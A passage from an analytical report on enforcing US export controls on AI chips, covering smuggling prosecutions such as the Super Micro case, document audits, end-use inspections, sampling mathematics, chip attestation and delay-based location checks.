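The builder has the documents up to the airport and can usually follow the carrier's tracking, but only the cloud company has the records from the data centre. US officials can look up the EEI filing without asking anyone. If the builder had shipped the servers straight from a factory in Taiwan, there would be no filing, because EEI covers only exports from the United States. Officials would then need the builder's records or help from customs officers in Taiwan or Malaysia.

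### Reconciling a sample

Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing a random sample of chips through these documents, from the manufacturer to the final data centre. Certification schemes for sustainable commodities already trace goods this way. BIS or the exporter's own compliance staff could do the tracing, as could outside auditors if BIS set up a system to accredit them.

The auditor first checks that the exporter had permission for the sale. She compares the parties, quantities and destinations in the purchase order, invoice, end-user statement and EEI filing with the licence, or with the exception the exporter relied on. Next, she uses the waybill, tracking data and warehouse records to check that the goods moved as declared. If she picks five of the 40 servers, she should find the same five serial numbers in the builder's shipping records and in the Johor inventory log. A waybill to Hong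 Kong would be an obvious problem, as would a log that lists only 32 servers.

Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the document review on an online platform that BIS would build. They note that BIS already has the authority to review such documents, but it's unclear how systematically it does so.

The sample can be fairly small if nobody has falsified the documents. Suppose an exporter has shipped 1,000 servers and smugglers have diverted 50 of them. A random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one diverted server, and the auditor would notice that its receiving report was missing.

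Suppose the smugglers have forged a receiving report for every diverted server, and each forgery has an 80 per cent chance of fooling her. If the forgeries succeed or fail independently, her chance of catching at least one falls to about 45 per cent. But one person probably made them all from the same template, so they will tend to succeed or fail together, and her chance is then only about 19 per cent. A larger sample would hardly improve it, so she would do better to call the warehouse.

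### Why the records thin out abroad

If the reseller takes delivery in Singapore and sells the servers to another company there, the resale creates no US export filing, and no customs record because the servers don't cross a border. The main evidence of the sale is an invoice in the reseller's files, which US officials can't easily inspect. If the new owner then sends the servers abroad, they travel under a new waybill that needn't mention the company that built them.

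Avellar and Grunewald therefore think the most practical use of this check is to confirm that American companies and their overseas subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers. They rate its effectiveness "low" because companies can forge documents or hide behind obscure corporate structures, and they expect it to work on its own only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

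The rating seems fair, partly because the documents aren't independent. The builder copies the end user's name from the end-user statement, and the forwarder copies it from the builder's papers into the export filing. If the statement is false, the documents will still match. An auditor learns more from parties that had no part in the lie, such as the airline that flew the cargo or a customs officer who opened it.

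Invoices can also mislead when nobody has lied. According to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*, Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's billings in one quarter, which increased American suspicion of the country. But a Singaporean minister told parliament in February 2025 that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore represented less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue. A multinational can pay through its Singapore office for servers it installs elsewhere, so the gap isn't evidence of smuggling, but it does mean that investigators can learn very little from a billing address about where chips are.

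Nvidia's filing for its 2026 financial year classified revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Outsiders can no longer tell from those figures how much Nvidia bills to Singapore.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The smugglers targeted in Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston investigation, lied to the seller about the end user and to customs about the goods. Texas businessman Alan Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That total includes chips that agents stopped, so it overstates what reached China.

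The Wire China reconstructed the purchases from the court papers. Hsu bought the chips from the server builder Lenovo. In the first deal, Hao Global paid $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. In November 2024, a logistics company drove the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina to New York, then flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

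Lenovo could have contacted the supposed American user, or asked more about a small Houston company that wanted up to 480 chips. The logistics company knew the boards were going to Asia, but it had no obvious reason to know what Hsu had told Lenovo. An auditor with both sets of records would have seen that they contradicted each other. Lenovo describes the deal as a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The court papers don't indicate that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

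Hao Global's bank also had reason to ask questions. The company received more than $50 million that originated in China. In January 2025, Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, sent it $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit.

The deposit was for a $55.6 million order, and this time Hsu named a Thai AI company as the end user. BIS agents detained the first part of the order in Atlanta in February 2025. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers then used warehouses around New York, where workers directed by Fanyue Gong covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN. The exporters allegedly declared the goods as "adapters" and sent them to Canada. The false labels didn't contradict the false declarations, so exposing the scheme required inspecting the chips themselves. BIS sent an undercover agent to a New Jersey warehouse in May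 2025 after receiving information that chips there were bound for China.

The court had set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. When The Wire China described the case in early 2026, Gong had pleaded not guilty and was awaiting a jury trial. Benlin Yuan, whom prosecutors accuse of organising people to inspect the relabelled chips for the Hong Kong buyer, was also awaiting a jury trial. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers this prosecution and four others. It mentions judgments and a decision excluding key evidence, but doesn't identify which cases they came from.

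### Servers that stopped in Malaysia and Thailand

A shipment can also reach the destination on its papers and then be sent on to another country. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that he and others smuggled more than $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore to China in 2023 and 2024. Exporting such servers to Malaysia or Singapore did not require a US licence at the time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment alleges that the group gave manufacturers false documents naming users in those two countries.

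One order was for 27 H100 servers at a total of about $7.6 million. That is about $281,000 each, almost exactly the round figure used earlier to estimate OBON's purchases. The packing list showed a shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. The list may have been accurate, since the alleged lie was about who would use the servers. EconoTimes notes that the paperwork appeared valid when the shipments left the United States.

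Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, one of Lui's associates told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 servers had gone to China. If so, an official in the transit country had information that the manufacturer needed. The newspaper doesn't report why the associate sent the email or whether the official acted on it.

The payments were suspicious too. Prosecutors say that in 2024 Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipment companies. It is unusual for a shipment company to pay for servers that someone else is supposed to use. The manufacturer wouldn't normally see who was paying Earthmade, but Earthmade's bank would. An auditor who asked for bank records along with the export documents could have compared the payer with the declared end user.

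Lui faces charges of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. He first appeared in court on the day of his arrest, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail because he might flee, NDTV Profit reports. The reports of his arrest mention no plea.

In a similar case involving Thailand, prosecutors in March 2026 charged two US citizens and a Chinese national with using a Thai front company to acquire controlled chips for shipment to China, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026). The case is separate from the Super Micro prosecution, which began the same month, and was still at the charging stage when Alvarez & Marsal described it in April. In such a scheme, the front company falsely claims that it will use the chips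 itself. The supplier could ask to see the company's data centre, and Thai customs might notice if the company imported servers and soon exported them.

### The 130 servers in Taiwan

A case in Taiwan involves an alleged false claim that servers would stay in the country. Prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August 2026, including an employee of Nvidia's Taiwanese operation and two from Super Micro, according to *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026). *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) counts eight, probably because the ninth faces separate charges of siphoning money from a distributor.

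Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary had stricter procedures than most sellers. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which relies on Digitimes, reports that the subsidiary sold B300 servers only to approved buyers, who had to sign an agreement not to reexport them to sanctioned parties. An order for eight or more servers triggered an on-site inspection. A trading firm called Flying Tiger Tech reportedly obtained approval and declared it would install 130 servers in Taiwan. Albatron Technology, a Super Micro distributor, placed the order for it.

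Prosecutors say 74 of the servers left Taiwan and reached Chinese customers by routes that included Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong. At eight chips per server, that is 592 chips. Taiwanese customs stopped the other 56, which the exporters had declared for Japan. An export declaration for Japan contradicts a promise to keep the same server in Taiwan, though neither document is suspicious on its own. Someone who could search Super Micro's sales records and Taiwan's export declarations together would have found the conflict. Stan doesn't say whether customs officers made that comparison or stopped the servers for another reason.

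Super Micro was well placed to notice because its own rules called for a visit. But prosecutors allege that some of the people who should have upheld that procedure helped to get around it. Eight of the defendants are charged with forgery and breach of trust, and the charges have not been proven.

### Singapore's use of fraud law

Singapore's prosecutors have used ordinary fraud law against people who allegedly lied to server suppliers. Police arrested nine people in February 2025, and prosecutors charged three of them. CNA's *S$55 million Good Class Bungalow seized* (2026) reports that the original charges involved about $390 million of servers. About $250 million of that related to the Aperia Group, whose chief executive was Alan Wei, and $140 million to a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

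Prosecutors allege that Wei and two colleagues told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. They also allege that the man who controlled Luxuriate Your Life told Super Micro that his company would keep the servers and lease them to others. The suppliers could have asked to see both companies' servers after delivery.

If later charges are right, a supplier with the right to audit Aperia's sales could also have exposed it through the company's invoices. In November 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, who worked for two other firms. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports from the charge sheets that these firms acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025.

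The 917 servers were worth more than $100 million. If the total was close to that figure, they cost about $109,000 each on average, less than half the price in Lui's order. Some probably had fewer or older chips. That fits the Singaporean authorities' statement that the equipment may have contained Nvidia chips, though not necessarily in every server.

Singapore's prosecutors can prove fraud without showing where the servers ended up, because the offence is lying to the supplier. In March 2025, the law and home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said the servers had gone to Malaysia but that the government didn't know for certain whether they had gone further, according to CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips*. A fraud charge works only if the supplier asked the buyer to state who the end user was.

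Shanmugam also stressed that Singapore had acted on an anonymous tip-off, not at the request of the United States. Singapore has its own reason to punish such lies, because foreign suppliers must be able to trust companies there. It has less reason to police a Chinese company's access to computing power when nobody has lied.

Wei and the Aperia companies are contesting all the charges. Their lawyers asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account and said the transactions had to comply with rules in several jurisdictions, according to a statement carried by The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. Prosecutors have now charged five people and six companies. Shi and his two firms are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

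### Malaysia's permits and disclosure plan

Malaysia has a larger economic stake in the chips themselves. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of its approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The United States was the largest foreign investor at about 60 billion ringgit, and China and Singapore each contributed about 38 billion.

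Malaysia can therefore agree with Washington more easily about smuggling than about rentals. Its data centres keep their equipment if chips can't leave the country, but they lose business if they can't serve Chinese customers. This difference may narrow if the new US rules push the sector towards American customers, as analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect.

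Malaysia's first measure, in force since 14 July 2025, requires companies to get a permit to export American high-performance AI chips from Malaysia or send them through it. *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (Profit by Pakistan Today, 2025) adds that they must give at least 30 days' notice if the item isn't on Malaysia's list of strategic goods. If the rule had applied earlier, anyone sending Lui's 27 servers on to China would have needed a Malaysian permit as well as an American licence.

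Malaysian officials decide who gets a permit under Malaysia's permit rule for AI chips, and the rule doesn't restrict who can use chips inside the country. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* therefore goes too far in calling it effectively an extension of US export controls. The rule also depends on honest declarations, because a customs officer won't ask for a chip permit if the papers describe the goods as adapters.

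On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that the country would also require data centres by law to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He explained that some parties had rented data centre space, imported chips and later reexported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Six days later, he said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had reexported chips in breach of US rules, and that he would need to see the shipping manifests before accusing anyone, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

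It is fair to want documents before making an accusation, and Malaysia should be better able than the United States to find them. American export filings can show that servers were bound for Malaysia, but Malaysian customs and the carriers hold the records of servers leaving the country.

Malaysia's disclosure requirement will cover only chips subject to US controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The government expects to put a data-centre bill before parliament in 2027. The trade ministry also wants information about data centres' customers, which it doesn't yet have. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. He added that colocation operators, which house other companies' equipment, may not know who ultimately uses the computers.

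Power readings could help officials check the declared number of chips. If a data centre has declared 1,000 eight-chip servers that draw 10 kilowatts each, it should use about 10 megawatts when they are busy, not counting cooling. A steady reading of 2 megawatts would suggest that most of the servers are idle or missing. But if 60 of the servers were diverted to China, consumption would fall by only 6 per cent, which an ordinary change in workload could hide. Other equipment, including chips that the operator doesn't have to declare, would use power too. The Vanguard USA cites Tom's Hardware's view that it is "virtually impossible" to count accelerators from power use alone.

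Johari also said operators would have to pay for electricity capacity that they reserve but don't use. This would make it more expensive for a front company to reserve power just to convince a supplier that it had somewhere to run its servers.

Malaysia's response to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's local subsidiary, shows how far it will follow the United States. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November Johari said he had no plans to investigate the company, because he couldn't see which law applied if it bought chips for its own use in data centres. By 18 November, Malaysia was investigating. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities later that month, the trade ministry had data-centre operators notified not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. Malaysian operators need American chips,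 and BIS now considers a country's enforcement record when it decides whether to license chip exports there.

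## Inspecting servers after delivery

Documents, permits and electricity readings can suggest that servers are missing, but confirming it usually requires a site visit. BIS calls its own visits end-use checks. In a pre-licence check, an officer visits a prospective buyer before BIS decides on a licence, to see whether the company is real and could use the goods. In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits after delivery and asks to see the goods.

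### How an end-use check works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 54 were pre-licence checks and 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. These figures cover all controlled goods, not only AI servers. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in the 2025 calendar year, so it visited the buyer before deciding on a licence in roughly one case in 560. It had no occasion to make such a visit for sales that needed no licence, which included most sales to Thailand and Singapore before November 2026.

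Export control officers, who work from American embassies and consulates, carried out about 88 per cent of the checks. Other embassy staff and agents sent from the United States can do them too. BIS had roughly a dozen export control officers abroad in 2024, with one in Singapore covering South-East Asia and Australasia. If there were still about 12 in 2025, each did an average of around 135 checks, or more than one every two working days. BIS reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff during 2026, so the workload may have fallen since.

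An American officer can enter a warehouse in Bangkok only if the company lets her in and the Thai government accepts American checks on its territory. Some governments control these visits more closely than others. China's commerce ministry, for example, arranges them itself and sends its own officials along. Surprise inspections are therefore difficult in many countries, even when a licence or contract obliges the buyer to cooperate.

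If BIS can't confirm that a company is genuine, it can put the company on its Unverified List. Sellers then can't use licence exceptions to supply that company, and they need a signed statement from it before shipping controlled goods that don't require a licence. Under a policy from October 2022, a government that blocks a check has 60 days to allow it before BIS puts the company on this list. If the government still blocks the check after another 60 days, BIS begins moving the company to the Entity List, which is more severe. In December 2022, BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because the Russian government had prevented checks. It also took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after officers were able to visit them.

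The 60-day periods put pressure on companies that expect to keep buying American goods, but a smuggling operation can move hundreds of millions of dollars of servers in a few weeks, before a single period ends. If a visit produces evidence that goods are missing, BIS can refuse licences, add the buyer to the Entity List or open a criminal investigation without waiting.

### What the inspector does on site

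Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure for inspecting data centres. Before the visit, the company sends the inspector its licence, its end-use statement, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, logs of the chips' arrival and the names of everyone who will accompany her. On site, she checks those people's credentials, compares a random sample of serial numbers with the list, looks for signs that someone has tampered with the labels, and confirms that the equipment works. She photographs what she has checked, with the time and location recorded in each image, and writes a report that BIS can use when it renews a licence or plans another visit.

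An inspector needs a reliable list of servers to compare with what she finds, but data centres generally have no duty to keep one for BIS. Even without a list, she can tell that most of the servers are somewhere else if the building is plainly too small to hold what the company bought.

A seller can make the same kind of visit if its contract allows. In the Super Micro case, the manufacturer and the Commerce Department each inspected the same buyer four months apart.

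### The Super Micro case

Prosecutors in New York charged three men in an indictment filed on 17 March 2026 and unsealed two days later. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71, co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, was general manager of its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The following account is the prosecutors', taken from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* and a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

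Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at Company-1, the South-East Asian buyer, which servers to order. Unnamed sources have identified Company-1 as OBON. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Of the $2.5 billion of servers that Company-1 bought, at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks, ending in mid-May 2025. Neither Super Micro nor the defendants had a licence for this.

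As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang and Company-1's executives managed the auditors' access. Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases as evidence that Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

In August 2025, the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors say the machines on show were non-working replicas in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented, and that the real servers had already gone to China. Scannell reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* that one auditor was elsewhere at the buyer's expense while Sun sent photographs and videos of the staged servers.

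Some of the same replicas were on display again that December, when the Commerce Department came to verify Company-1's purchases. A surveillance recording dated 18 December, the day before the inspection, allegedly shows Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, attaching them to the replicas and their boxes, and repacking the replicas in Super Micro packaging. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered questions.

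Singh, Freifeld and Nellis write in *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions* (2026) that the labels came off the real servers. The Justice Department's press release doesn't give the labels' origin. If the real servers had left months earlier, the men were probably moving labels between replicas and boxes, or using original labels that someone had kept.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Sun also pleaded not guilty at that hearing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw pleads not guilty to Nvidia smuggling charges*. He later pleaded guilty to four counts of conspiracy, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists as conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods,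 defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The original indictment did not charge him with the obstruction count.

Sun seems to have pleaded guilty on Thursday 8 October, since *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) had reported the plea by 10 October. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement 12 November, which may be the date of a later version or filing. The agreement requires him to give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask. He is under home detention in New York, and the court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

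Sun's plea establishes his guilt on those counts, but prosecutors still have to prove their case against Liaw. Liaw's lawyers can point out that Sun has a reason to please the government. Liaw is free on a $5 million bond. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave his trial date as 2 November 2026, but EconoTimes reported on 1 December that he was due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan.

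Super Micro is not a defendant, as the company stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, has argued that the three men deceived the company too. In August 2026, after an independent review, Super Micro said its current senior management had not known of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. That statement doesn't cover Liaw, who had already left.

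### Why the replicas could pass

If the prosecutors are right, the August audit showed only that a warehouse contained the expected number of machines that looked like Super Micro servers. A non-working replica can pass an audit only if nobody switches it on or the person who does is part of the deception. The auditor was not there to switch anything on and saw only what Sun chose to film.

Even without spotting a replica, the auditors had reason for doubt, because servers are expensive to leave unused. At $280,000 each, the round figure used earlier for OBON's purchases, 2,107 servers would have cost about $590 million. Spread over a five-year working life, that is more than $320,000 for each day they sat in a warehouse. A buyer may have to store servers for a few months before a new data centre opens, but Company-1 should then have been able to show the auditors the building and say when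 the servers would move in.

Even if every machine had been real, the count would have been incomplete, because it came to less than a quarter of the roughly 8,900 servers in the earlier estimate of Company-1's purchases. The audit may have been meant to cover only certain orders, but someone still needed to ask about the rest.

The December inspection checked serial numbers and the buyer's explanations, and Company-1 could prepare for both because it knew the officer was coming. Matching stickers show only that someone put the right stickers on the boxes. Sun's alleged impersonation could work because the officer had to rely on the buyer's side to say who was in the room, which is why Avellar and Grunewald want companies to submit names and credentials in advance. The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection and doesn't say whether it fooled the officer.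 Prosecutors brought charges three months after the inspection.

Timing limited what either visit could achieve. Even a perfect inspection in August could not have recovered the $510 million of servers, which had left for China about three months earlier, though it could have stopped Super Micro from supplying Company-1 again.

### How many servers to check

An inspector rarely has time to examine every server, so she checks a random sample. If a share *f* of the servers on her list is missing, the probability that she will find any one server she checks is 1 − *f*. The probability that she will find all *n* servers in her sample is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the probability that she will discover at least one missing server is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

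If a tenth of the servers are missing, an inspector who checks 29 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If only a hundredth are missing, she needs 299 checks for the same chance. The table is based on ten minutes per check.

| Share of servers missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 5 | 50 minutes |
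| One tenth | 29 | About 5 hours |
| One twentieth | 59 | About 10 hours |
| One hundredth | 299 | About 50 hours |
| One thousandth | 2,995 | About 500 hours |

The number of checks needed depends little on the size of the site, so a sample of 29 works about as well for 30,000 servers as for 300. The formula slightly overstates the number at smaller sites because it ignores that an inspector won't check the same server twice. With 2,107 servers and 21 missing, she would need about 280 checks instead of 299.

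An inspector therefore needs to sample only a few servers to catch a buyer that has sold much of its stock, but many to catch one that has sold a little. At a large site, even a small share can be a lot of hardware. One per cent of 30,000 servers is 300 servers, worth about $84 million at the same price.

The inspector also has to choose the servers herself. If the data centre's staff decide which racks to open, they can lead her to full ones, and the formula no longer applies. The 95 per cent chance of detection applies only if she visits the site. If BIS visited one site in five each year, chosen at random, a smuggler with a tenth of its servers missing would have only a 19 per cent chance of being caught that year.

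### When a dummy fills the gap

The formula holds only if the inspector notices when a server is missing. If a dummy replaces each missing server and passes a check with probability d, each check finds a problem with probability f × (1 − d). When 10% of the servers are dummies and 90% of dummies pass, the inspector needs 299 checks, the same number as if 1% of the servers were missing with no dummies in their place. If every dummy passes, no number of checks will reveal a problem.

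Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it treats each dummy as a separate chance to spot the fraud. Dummies from one workshop will look alike, so an inspector who accepts the first will probably accept them all. If she has a 10 per cent chance of recognising that design as fake, inspecting more servers can't raise her chance of catching the fraud above 10 per cent.

Prosecutors allege that the real servers were already gone by the time of the August audit. If so, checking one or two machines with a test that no replica could pass would have been enough to reveal the problem. Super Micro's team instead counted 2,107 machines, but the count could not show whether the real servers were there because it did not distinguish them from replicas.

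An inspector could expose the replicas described in the indictment by switching them on. But a more careful smuggler could put cheap older chips in a replica and alter its software to display the expected model and serial number, so the inspector needs evidence that software can't fake.

Advanced AI chips can already prove their identity through attestation, which relies on a secret cryptographic key embedded in the hardware. The inspector connects her own laptop and sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key. The laptop then checks the signature against a public record that the manufacturer issued for that chip. A dummy chip can't produce the signature because it doesn't have the key. Replaying a recording of an earlier session doesn't work either, because the inspector sends a different number each time.

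With this test, d is close to zero, and 29 checks are again enough to detect that a tenth of the chips are missing. A dummy with an internet connection could still pass by forwarding the number to the real chip in Shenzhen and returning its answer. The inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the machine from any network first. A smuggler could also bring in genuine servers from another site for the day. Inspectors could catch this by recording the identity of every chip they test and visiting a company's sites at the same time.

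Attestation takes longer than reading a serial number off a sticker, and boxed servers have to be unpacked and connected to power. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest screening with serial numbers first, then confirming with attestation. At Company-1's warehouse, the auditors could have counted all the boxes, picked 29 at random and powered up those servers one at a time. Each server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the auditors would have needed a suitable power supply but not a data centre.

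### Fixed cameras

Cameras can replace some visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings to monitor nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled ones at missile-engine test stands. Avellar and Grunewald propose similar monitoring for AI chips. Each camera would hold a cryptographic certificate that identifies it, stamp its pictures with the time and location, and sit in view of at least one other camera, which would record anyone tampering with it.

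Once installed, cameras cost less than repeated visits, and they cover the months between inspections. A camera running in Company-1's warehouse from the first delivery could have recorded workers repacking real servers and taking them away. A camera installed in August would have been far less useful, because a replica and a real server look the same on video.

A smuggler could also replace the picture with a computer-generated one. Avellar and Grunewald would make this harder by using encrypted streams that the auditor controls and by asking staff to do unexpected things on camera. Laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around guarded items, would give a smuggler a second system to deceive. The equipment isn't entirely ready, because the IAEA's cameras are not on sale and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the most suitable commercial model they found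 records time and location in its footage.

Data centre operators will probably object to cameras more than to occasional visits from an inspector. Many house equipment for several customers, some of whom chose the site for its privacy, and a permanent camera would let an outsider see who comes and goes.

### Walkthroughs directed by an auditor

In a live walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the data centre and follows an auditor's instructions by video link. The auditor might ask to see the outside of the building, a particular rack, and the serial numbers of ten servers chosen from the inventory. She can also have the employee hold up a code she has just made up, which shows that the video isn't a recording. A walkthrough takes a few hours of staff time and no travel, so BIS or a seller could do one often, or use one to follow up a suspicion.

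Sun could decide what to film and when for the videos he allegedly sent to the absent auditor. An auditor giving live instructions could have told him to open a box of her choice and plug in the server.

Even so, the company under inspection holds the camera, and the auditor can't feel the weight of a server or pick at the edge of a label. She could partly make up for this by combining the walkthrough with attestation, sending a random number during the call for a chosen chip to sign. But she couldn't make sure remotely that the machine was off the network, so the company could forward the number to a real chip elsewhere more easily than during a visit.

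Like visits in person, cameras and walkthroughs cover only the sites the inspector knows about. Avellar and Grunewald point to Iraq, where the IAEA's system, built around inspecting facilities, contributed to its failure to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme. A company could similarly keep one data centre in order and divert chips through another that it never declared.

### Asking for a chip back

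BIS could have owners send chips to its staff instead of inspecting them on site. Avellar and Grunewald propose that it pick serial numbers at random from an ownership registry and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would confirm each chip's identity and return it. A missed deadline would lead to an investigation or a visit.

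The sampling formula applies here too. If 90 per cent of a buyer's chips are missing, one request has a 90 per cent chance of naming a missing chip, and two requests have a 99 per cent chance of naming at least one. A single request to Company-1 in the summer of 2025 would probably have caused it serious trouble, if the staff who received the chip checked more than its label.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would be only a small burden, because data centres already swap out failed chips. They cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, which found that about 0.45 per cent needed physical replacement each year. This rate is rather uncertain, since it amounts to fewer than five chips a year.

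How much returns would add to that work depends on how many chips the owner has. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting that a tenth are missing, BIS needs to request 29 chips from an owner of any size. An owner of 100,000 chips already replaces about 450 a year, so 29 more would hardly matter. An owner of 2,000 replaces about nine, so 29 requests would roughly quadruple its swaps. Requesting only nine from that owner would lower the chance of detection to 61 per cent. The argument is therefore convincing for large cloud companies but weaker for small ones, unless BIS accepts a lower chance of detecting their missing chips.

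Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could lend owners a spare chip while theirs was away for inspection. Newer hardware may be harder to send in. Several chips in Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks share a tray with other components, so an owner might have to send the whole tray. Embassies would need secure storage and staff trained to recognise chips, so Avellar and Grunewald would start in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

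The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but it can't prove this on its own, because a courier can fly from southern China to Bangkok in a few hours. BIS could require owners to use an established shipping company, whose records would show where it collected the parcel. A smuggler might also move the requested serial number onto a different chip. Attestation would expose the swap, but the embassy would need a machine to run the chip in.

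| Method | Main costs | Intrusion | Main weakness | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Travel and officers' time | Outsiders enter the server rooms | Buyers can prepare for announced visits | High |
| Fixed cameras | Installation and monitoring | Constant view of the site | Replicas look real; someone can fake the feed | Medium |
| Directed walkthrough | A few hours of staff time | Temporary view of the site | The company holds the camera | Medium |
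| Random return | Shipping, lost computing time, embassy staff | No visitor, but the owner gives up a chip for days | Swapped serial numbers; needs a record of owners | High |

The replacement rate also gives suppliers an easy way to check on buyers. Nvidia told Singh and colleagues that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, so whoever runs them has to find spare parts elsewhere. A buyer running 71,000 chips, the earlier estimate for OBON's purchases, would need about 320 replacements a year at a rate of 0.45 per cent. If a buyer of that size never reported a failed chip, its supplier would have good reason to ask whether the servers were running at all. A lack of reports from a buyer with 400 chips would mean very little, because that buyer should expect fewer than two failures a year.

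## Checking a chip's location remotely

Attestation, in which a chip signs a random number to prove its identity, also works over the internet. Timing the reply gives a maximum distance to the chip. Avellar and Grunewald call this delay-based location verification. It is the only one of their ten methods they rate both "high" for effectiveness and "not invasive".

### From a delay to a distance

The check needs a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known position.

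1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with the secret key built into it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against the manufacturer's record for that chip.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round trip equals about 100 km of fibre between the chip and the landmark. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 500 km away. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for running such checks over mobile networks, uses the same conversion.

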